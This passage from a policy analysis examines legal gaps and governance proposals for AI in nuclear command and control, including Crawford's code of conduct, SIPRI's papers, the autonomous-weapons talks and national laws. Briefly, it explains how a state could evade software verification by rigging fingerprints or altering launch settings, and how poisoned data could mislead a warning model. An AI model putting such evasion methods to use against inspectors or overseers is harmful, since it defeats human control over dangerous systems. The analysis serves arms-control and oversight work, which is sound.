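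The fact-finding commission under Article 90 of Additional Protocol I is closer to what an investigation would need. Its 15 members can inquire into alleged grave breaches and other serious violations. But both states must have accepted its authority, in advance or for the particular inquiry, and Britain is the only nuclear-armed state that has done so in advance. The commission may not publish its findings unless all the parties to the conflict ask it to. It received its first assignment only in 2017, when the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe asked it to lead an inquiry into an explosion that had hit one of its patrols in eastern Ukraine.

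### National courts

The Geneva Conventions require every party to search for people suspected of grave breaches, whatever their nationality, and to try them or hand them over for trial, so courts in almost every country could in principle hear a case. But serving heads of state and government are immune from criminal trial in other countries' courts, as the International Court of Justice confirmed in a 2002 case about a Congolese foreign minister. Planners and generals have less protection, but another country would still have to arrest them and obtain evidence.

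Claims for compensation have also failed. In 1963 a Tokyo court found that the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had violated international law, but it dismissed the survivors' claims against the Japanese government. They had sued their own government because it had given up its citizens' claims against the United States in the peace treaty.

American courts are reluctant to review such decisions. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan. Its owners sued, saying the government had wrongly linked the factory to terrorism and chemical weapons, but in 2010 a federal appeals court refused to hear their claims because the decision to attack was a political question. In 2017 another appeals court dismissed a case that the Marshall Islands had brought over Article VI, partly because judges could not enforce that article directly. The victims of a mistaken nuclear launch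 would face the same obstacles.

### Why claims about human control are hard to verify

Any court or inspector would need to know how the system worked, which governments have strong reasons to keep secret. An enemy who learned how a warning model recognises missiles could design decoys to fool it, and one who learned how software routes launch orders could try to block those orders. Even an honest government would therefore probably refuse an inspection, and other states could not tell whether it had something to hide.

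Access would not be enough either. If a state claimed that no launch order leaves its command system until an officer approves it, inspectors trying to confirm this would have to establish that they had seen all the code, that the real command computers ran that code, and that nobody changed it after they left. They could compare a digital fingerprint of the approved code with one from the machine. But the state owns the machine, and could rig it to report the right fingerprint or keep a second system elsewhere.

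Counting missiles is easier than checking software because silos and submarines are large, expensive and slow to replace, and satellites can observe many of them. Software can change in minutes without any visible difference in the control room or on its screens. For example, an engineer could alter one setting so that the system proceeded unless an officer objected within 60 seconds, instead of waiting for the officer's approval.

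Inspectors could copy every parameter of a learned model and still not know how it would respond to an unusual sensor reading. They would also have to judge whether officers had the time and information to reject the model's output, which depends on training and on the pace of a crisis. A state could pass every check on its code even if its officers approved every output without review.

Evidence is no easier to obtain after an accident, because the launching state holds the logs. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain refused to give the International Court of Justice certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the judges did not treat the refusal as evidence against it. But they accepted that a victim may rely more freely on indirect evidence when the other state controls the place where the events occurred. A claimant might therefore prove an accidental launch from radar tracks and wreckage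 without ever learning whether an officer or a program caused it.

### What these rules do before a war

Legal enforcement could matter after a single accidental launch, because both governments could remain in place, with strong reasons to argue over responsibility instead of escalating. After a full exchange between large arsenals, it would probably be irrelevant, because the judges, the evidence and the accused might all be gone. The threat of a trial is also unlikely to deter a leader who is willing to risk the country's destruction.

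The rules can also apply before any weapon is launched. Boutin argues that a state is responsible if it fails to ensure, during development or procurement, that a military AI system complies with the state's obligations. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, some breaches require no damage, which supports the general point. For example, a government that has promised to enact a law breaks its promise by failing to do so, even if nobody is harmed. Similarly, a party to Additional Protocol I that adopts a new automatic launch system without the required legal review is already in breach, unless it can show that the Protocol does not cover nuclear weapons. Other parties could demand a review if they learned of the system.

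Individual guilt may matter most to the people who would have to carry out an order. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, subordinates cannot rely on a manifestly unlawful order as a defence, and many national military codes have a similar rule. In 2017 General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, said publicly that he would tell the president if a nuclear order was illegal, and that officers who carried out an unlawful order could go to prison. He expected the president to ask for lawful options instead. His remarks show that the prospect of punishment was part of how a senior nuclear commander understood his job, though nobody can know how he would have acted in a crisis with minutes to decide.

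Officers are less likely to object to an unlawful launch order when AI hides the facts that would make it look unlawful. An officer who sees an estimate of 4,000 deaths has less reason to object than one who sees 13,000. If retaliation is automatic, officials cannot object at the moment of launch. They can object only while the government is designing the system or when it orders them to switch it on.

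## Proposals for closing the gaps

Courts would mostly act after a launch, so proposals to close these gaps focus on what governments could agree or enact beforehand. A broad code of conduct would cover the warning and planning software where AI is most likely to be used. Governments have been more willing to make the narrower promise that a person will make the final decision.

### A code of conduct for NC3

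Emily Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney, notes that no treaty mentions nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and that the nuclear-armed states follow no common standard in building it. In *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct* (2026), she thinks a treaty is unlikely because governments keep their command systems secret and have grown reluctant to make binding agreements on security, so she has drafted a non-binding code.

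Crawford's model for a code on nuclear command, control and communications is the 2002 Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation. Its 144 subscribing states promise to announce missile launches in advance and to report each year on their missile policies. The subscribers include the United States, Russia, Britain, France and India, and Crawford takes this as a sign that most nuclear-armed states might accept her code. The precedent is weaker than she suggests. Other countries can often detect a missile launch anyway, so announcing one reveals little, whereas describing a warning system could help an enemy defeat it.

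| Rules | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obey the UN Charter's limits on threatening or using force | Existing law |
| 2–3 | Follow the law of armed conflict, including distinction and proportionality | Existing law |
| 4–5 | Train nuclear personnel in the law, including the duty to refuse manifestly illegal orders | Existing law |
| 6 | Respect neutral states | Existing law |
| 7, 14 | Set up an accountable national command, require two people for a launch, and keep the launch decision out of AI's hands | Best practice |
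| 8, 9, 13 | Keep weapons away from command posts and sensors, and keep NC3 technology separate from other systems | Best practice |
| 10–12 | Maintain a secure hotline, and do not attack or interfere with another nuclear-armed state's high command or NC3 | Best practice |
| 15 | Create a body to monitor compliance | Best practice |

Crawford also finds a legal basis in the general duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to other states. She infers that a government must minimise the risk of an accidental launch, and perhaps warn a country that a missile launched by mistake is on its way.

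Only Rules 7 and 14 mention AI. Rule 7 requires at least two authorised people to agree to a launch, and Crawford advises against letting automation or AI replace them "at present". The rule covers "all launch decisions", so on a literal reading the American president could no longer decide alone. If it applies only to carrying out the order, the United States already complies. Either way, its main purpose is to stop one person from launching illegally, and it may not prevent a launch based on a mistaken report, because two people who see the same report may well agree.

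Crawford's Rule 14 requires "humans on the decision chain" and forbids leaving a launch decision to AI software. She wants the rule to prevent false positives like the Soviet alarm of 1983. Petrov doubted that alarm, but officers might believe a more convincing one. Crawford discusses corrupted data and automation bias, but none of her rules requires governments to test a model or to show officers the separate sensor readings.

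Some other rules would affect AI without naming it. Under Rule 3, governments would record how planners choose targets and assess civilian harm, and Rule 4 would involve legal advisers at every stage leading to a launch. In the target-options case, an adviser could have asked whether the estimate of 4,000 deaths included fallout. Rule 9 would keep nuclear communications off conventional military networks, which is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's plan to integrate NC3 with its other command systems.

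Rule 13 would stop a state from sharing software unique to its NC3 with another state's NC3, so two allies could not run the same specialised warning model. An outside supplier could still sell both allies a general-purpose model, because such a model is not unique to NC3.

The code would partly close the gap in the law by giving states a common standard. It could also reduce ambiguity, since under Rule 1 each government should state what it counts as an armed attack and whether it believes it may use force against an imminent one. But governments could keep those statements classified. The code would add no binding duties, and Crawford's monitoring body would encourage compliance but have no power to inspect, so the enforcement gap would remain.

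### SIPRI's proposals

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published two papers on the subject in 2025. One of them, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, March 2025), proposes that all nine nuclear-armed states commit to keeping nuclear decisions under human control. The states would also identify the nuclear systems in which advanced AI worries them most and agree on technical limits for each.

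The general promise would stay the same while the limits changed with the technology. SIPRI's researchers favour this design because a limit based on a model's technical features would soon be out of date. It is also hard to regulate a model by its purpose. In 2024, for example, the Chinese military adapted a public language model from the American company Meta for intelligence analysis.

Su and colleagues consider the access needed for verification "practically impossible", so they would begin with measures that build confidence. Allies could agree on how to test military AI, and governments could later exchange the results of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. States could also develop a norm against poisoning the data that safety-critical systems depend on. In the false-warning case, this norm would address a danger that a promise of human control does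 not, because an enemy can mislead the person in control by corrupting a warning model's data.

In the second paper, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, from October, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) make a more specific proposal, an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. They consider it achievable because no state is thought to operate such a system yet. The ban might have to cover every autonomous platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, since a government could otherwise evade it by calling a platform conventional.

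The drafters would have to decide whether "autonomous" describes the weapon platform or the command system that launches it. Russia is reportedly developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that would steer itself after launch. A ban on autonomous platforms would cover Poseidon even if a person had ordered the launch, but it might not cover a command system that automatically retaliates with ordinary missiles.

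Su and colleagues doubt that states will give up whole categories of technology, so they also propose rules on behaviour. Their model is the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set procedures to avoid incidents at sea. A modern version might regulate how AI-guided drones behave near submarines that carry nuclear missiles. Other governments could observe that behaviour more easily than inspect code.

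In a March paper, SIPRI suggested that a separate forum for talks on AI and nuclear weapons could be valuable, but by October it thought one unrealistic because relations between the nuclear-armed states were so poor. It now favours existing talks, including the summits on military AI and an informal American-led initiative on nuclear disarmament. Officials from more than 40 states attend the initiative, including some from nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. Neither forum can bind states, so at first these talks could only clarify what human control means and fill some of the gaps in the law with voluntary standards.

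### A joint statement by the five nuclear-weapon States

The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China could take a smaller step by jointly promising to keep nuclear decisions under human control. Su and colleagues believe that the five already accept this as an implicit norm. The United States tried to negotiate a joint promise, but Russia was reportedly reluctant to engage. In December 2024 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's land-based missile forces, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He was describing the technology's limits, so Russia remains free to change its position as the technology improves.

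The statement would not cover India, Israel, North Korea or Pakistan. SIPRI's March paper warns that the five might therefore see any limits they accept as a disadvantage. This concern is a better argument against restricting warning or planning software than against keeping the launch decision human, because India has promised to keep that decision human and Pakistan supports doing so.

The five states would also have to choose whether to bind themselves. Merely describing their policies would add little to the promises most of them have already made, but a clear undertaking that they showed was meant to be binding would partly close the legal gap on automatic launch for them.

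Su and colleagues suggest that the UN Security Council could endorse such a declaration. An endorsement alone would not create a duty, but the Council can also pass binding resolutions. In resolution 1540 of 2004, it barred every UN member from helping non-state groups acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution requiring a human launch decision would bind all nine nuclear-armed states without ratification, but any of the Council's five permanent members could veto it.

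### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In October 2026 the General Assembly's First Committee approved a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument on autonomous weapons, with 163 votes in favour, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by the international campaign Stop Killer Robots.

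The convention's Seventh Review Conference followed in Geneva in November. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Russia's opposition weakened the final text, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and activists also blamed the United States.

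On 21 November the conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol, but no state has accepted a new restriction. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, calling the decision a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC called the decision a missed opportunity.

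The convention covers only conventional weapons, so a new protocol would not directly govern nuclear ones. States could still borrow the protocol's definition of an autonomous weapon for a nuclear treaty. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes such weapons as systems that can select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions. That description leaves out decision-support software, including the models in the false-warning and target-options cases, because a person still orders the attack.

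A definition based on who selects the targets does not clearly cover automatic retaliation. If planners chose the targets years earlier, the system determines only when to fire, and its owner could argue that people selected the targets. A nuclear treaty would therefore need a definition based on who orders the launch.

The talks may be more useful for defining human control. A 2024 UN report summarised what states consider necessary, including enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, and the ability to interrupt or switch off the system. Officers who cannot inspect a supplier's warning model would struggle to meet the information requirement. But a standard written for conventional weapons could be too weak for nuclear command and control. The United States, for example, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for autonomous weapons in general, but promises to keep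 a human in the loop for nuclear ones.

### A treaty on human control

States could instead negotiate a separate treaty on nuclear command. It would close the gap only for the states that joined it, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the existing Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

Treaty drafters would have to prevent governments from claiming that switching on an automatic system counts as the human decision to use nuclear weapons. They could borrow the American position in the 1966 NPT talks, which ruled out general approval in advance. This wording would prohibit automatic retaliation but still let leaders authorise surviving officers to decide on a response.

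Governments that fear a surprise attack on their leaders would have a serious objection to banning automatic launch systems. The treaty could still let officers in a bunker make the decision, as in the arrangement Perimeter's former insiders describe. But a state that did not trust its officers to survive might respond to the ban by launching earlier, on the evidence of its sensors.

### National legislation

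National legislatures can act without a treaty. In 2023 members of both houses of the US Congress introduced a bill to prohibit spending federal money "to launch a nuclear weapon using an autonomous weapons system". Congress later adopted a weaker statement of policy in its defence act for 2025. A spending ban would be harder for a president to disregard, but a later Congress could repeal it, and it would bind only the United States.

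The main advantage of legislation is that a legislature can require officials to show a secret system to its own cleared inspectors, access that no government would readily give a rival. This could narrow the enforcement gap within one country, though other governments would still have to take the result on trust.

SIPRI's October report proposes stricter national standards for AI in nuclear systems, modelled on the European Union's AI Act, which places heavier duties on providers of riskier civilian systems. Such standards could also apply to contractors. A government could require an outside supplier to hand over its test data and give up the power to update the model remotely.

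Su and colleagues also suggest a shutdown mechanism, drawing on a promise that large technology companies made at an AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Officers could safely switch off a faulty warning model if they still had direct readings from the sensors. A switch is much less useful for a system that retaliates automatically, because nobody may be left to operate it.

### Latin America's nuclear-weapon-free zone

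Latin American governments prohibited nuclear weapons in their region with the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1967. More than 20 states signed it at first, and every country in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined. *Latin America's Long Game* (Anduiza, 2026) describes the treaty as a viable alternative to a failing system of nuclear agreements, and reports that the region is now trying to keep AI out of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). This would go further than requiring human control, because it would exclude even models that only advise.

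No Latin American state has nuclear weapons, so a ban among these states on AI in nuclear command would not change any command system. But in a protocol to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, all five nuclear-weapon States undertake not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. In a new protocol, they could also promise that no automatic system would launch nuclear weapons at the treaty's zone. This would not prevent an automatic launch against a country elsewhere.

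A regional treaty could do more to restrict suppliers if its members promised not to provide AI for any other country's nuclear command, and to stop their companies from doing so. The NPT has no express rule on non-nuclear states supplying such AI. Latin America is not a major source of this technology, so the promise would matter more if countries such as Germany and Japan made it too.

### The case against new rules

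In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. Two months later the United States voted against both of the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI.

There are good reasons to be cautious about international limits on AI in nuclear command and control. An international body might take years to agree on a limit, which new technology could then make obsolete. A limit on warning software could prevent a country from adopting a model that catches false alarms, and a government that obeyed the limit could fall behind one that secretly ignored it. These arguments are much weaker against a rule that a person must order each launch, which the United States already says it follows. The United States could also object to control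 by international bodies and still negotiate an agreement directly with Russia and China.

Russia has long argued in the autonomous-weapons talks that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply whatever technology a state uses, and a special treaty might encourage governments to treat anything it omitted as permitted. Russia's argument largely holds in the target-options case, because planners who omit fallout from a casualty estimate already breach their duty to take precautions. The argument is much weaker for launch on warning, because no rule sets a minimum standard for the evidence that an attack is under way.

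Some opponents of nuclear weapons worry that if states agree that a human must decide to use these weapons, they may seem to accept that a human can do so lawfully. Su and colleagues report that officials from non-nuclear states raised this concern in closed meetings about an American-led declaration on military AI. The February 2023 draft contained a promise of human control over nuclear use, but the United States removed that promise before other countries endorsed the text that November.

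Crawford's code is open to the same criticism, because it sets out how states can ensure that they carry out only lawful nuclear orders, while the ICRC doubts that any nuclear strike could be lawful. She presents the code as a second-best option while states refuse to give up the weapons. Drafters can reduce the risk by adding that a rule does not make nuclear use lawful, much as the General Assembly demanded human control only "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". The criticism is a poor reason to leave automatic launch unregulated.

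Other critics think promises of human control achieve too little. Su and colleagues quote experts who say that, without benchmarks, these promises offer "little more than an illusion of safety".

### The false warning under three rules

The false-warning case shows why a rule's scope matters. Suppose a model merges satellite and radar data and produces an attack warning, although the radar alone shows nothing. Officers pass on the warning without checking the radar. The leader orders a launch, and two officers carry it out.

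Three rules could apply to these events: Crawford's set of best practices, a simple ban on launching without a human order, and a hypothetical rule on warning systems. The hypothetical rule would require officers to compare readings from independent sensors before telling the leader that an attack is under way, and would allow them to reject the model's report.

| Rule | Does the launch breach it? | Would compliance have prevented the launch? |
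|---|---|---|
| Crawford's best practices | Only if Rule 7 requires two people to share the decision itself | Perhaps, if the second person had asked about the radar |
| Bare ban on autonomous launch | No | No |
| Rule on warning systems | Yes | Probably, because the radar showed no attack |

The launch satisfies Crawford's Rule 14 because people took part in the decision and the AI did not make it. Her Rule 4 offers some further protection, since a legal adviser in the room might ask what evidence supports the warning. The launch may also be an unlawful use of force, but that follows from the UN Charter, which Rule 1 only restates.

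Officers could follow the rule on warning systems and still report an attack that was not happening if an enemy falsified the satellite and radar data together. In a real attack, satellites may detect a launch minutes before the missiles come within radar range, and a government that plans to launch on warning would lose some of that time while its officers waited for the second reading. It would probably demand an exception for attacks that leave only a few minutes to respond, which is when officers are most likely to make mistakes.

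An international version of this rule would be difficult to enforce, because other governments could hardly tell whether officers inside a secret warning centre had checked the radar. But a state benefits from adopting the rule even if its rivals don't, because the rule reduces the state's own risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. The American bomber command ordered a similar check after the false alarms of 1980, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.
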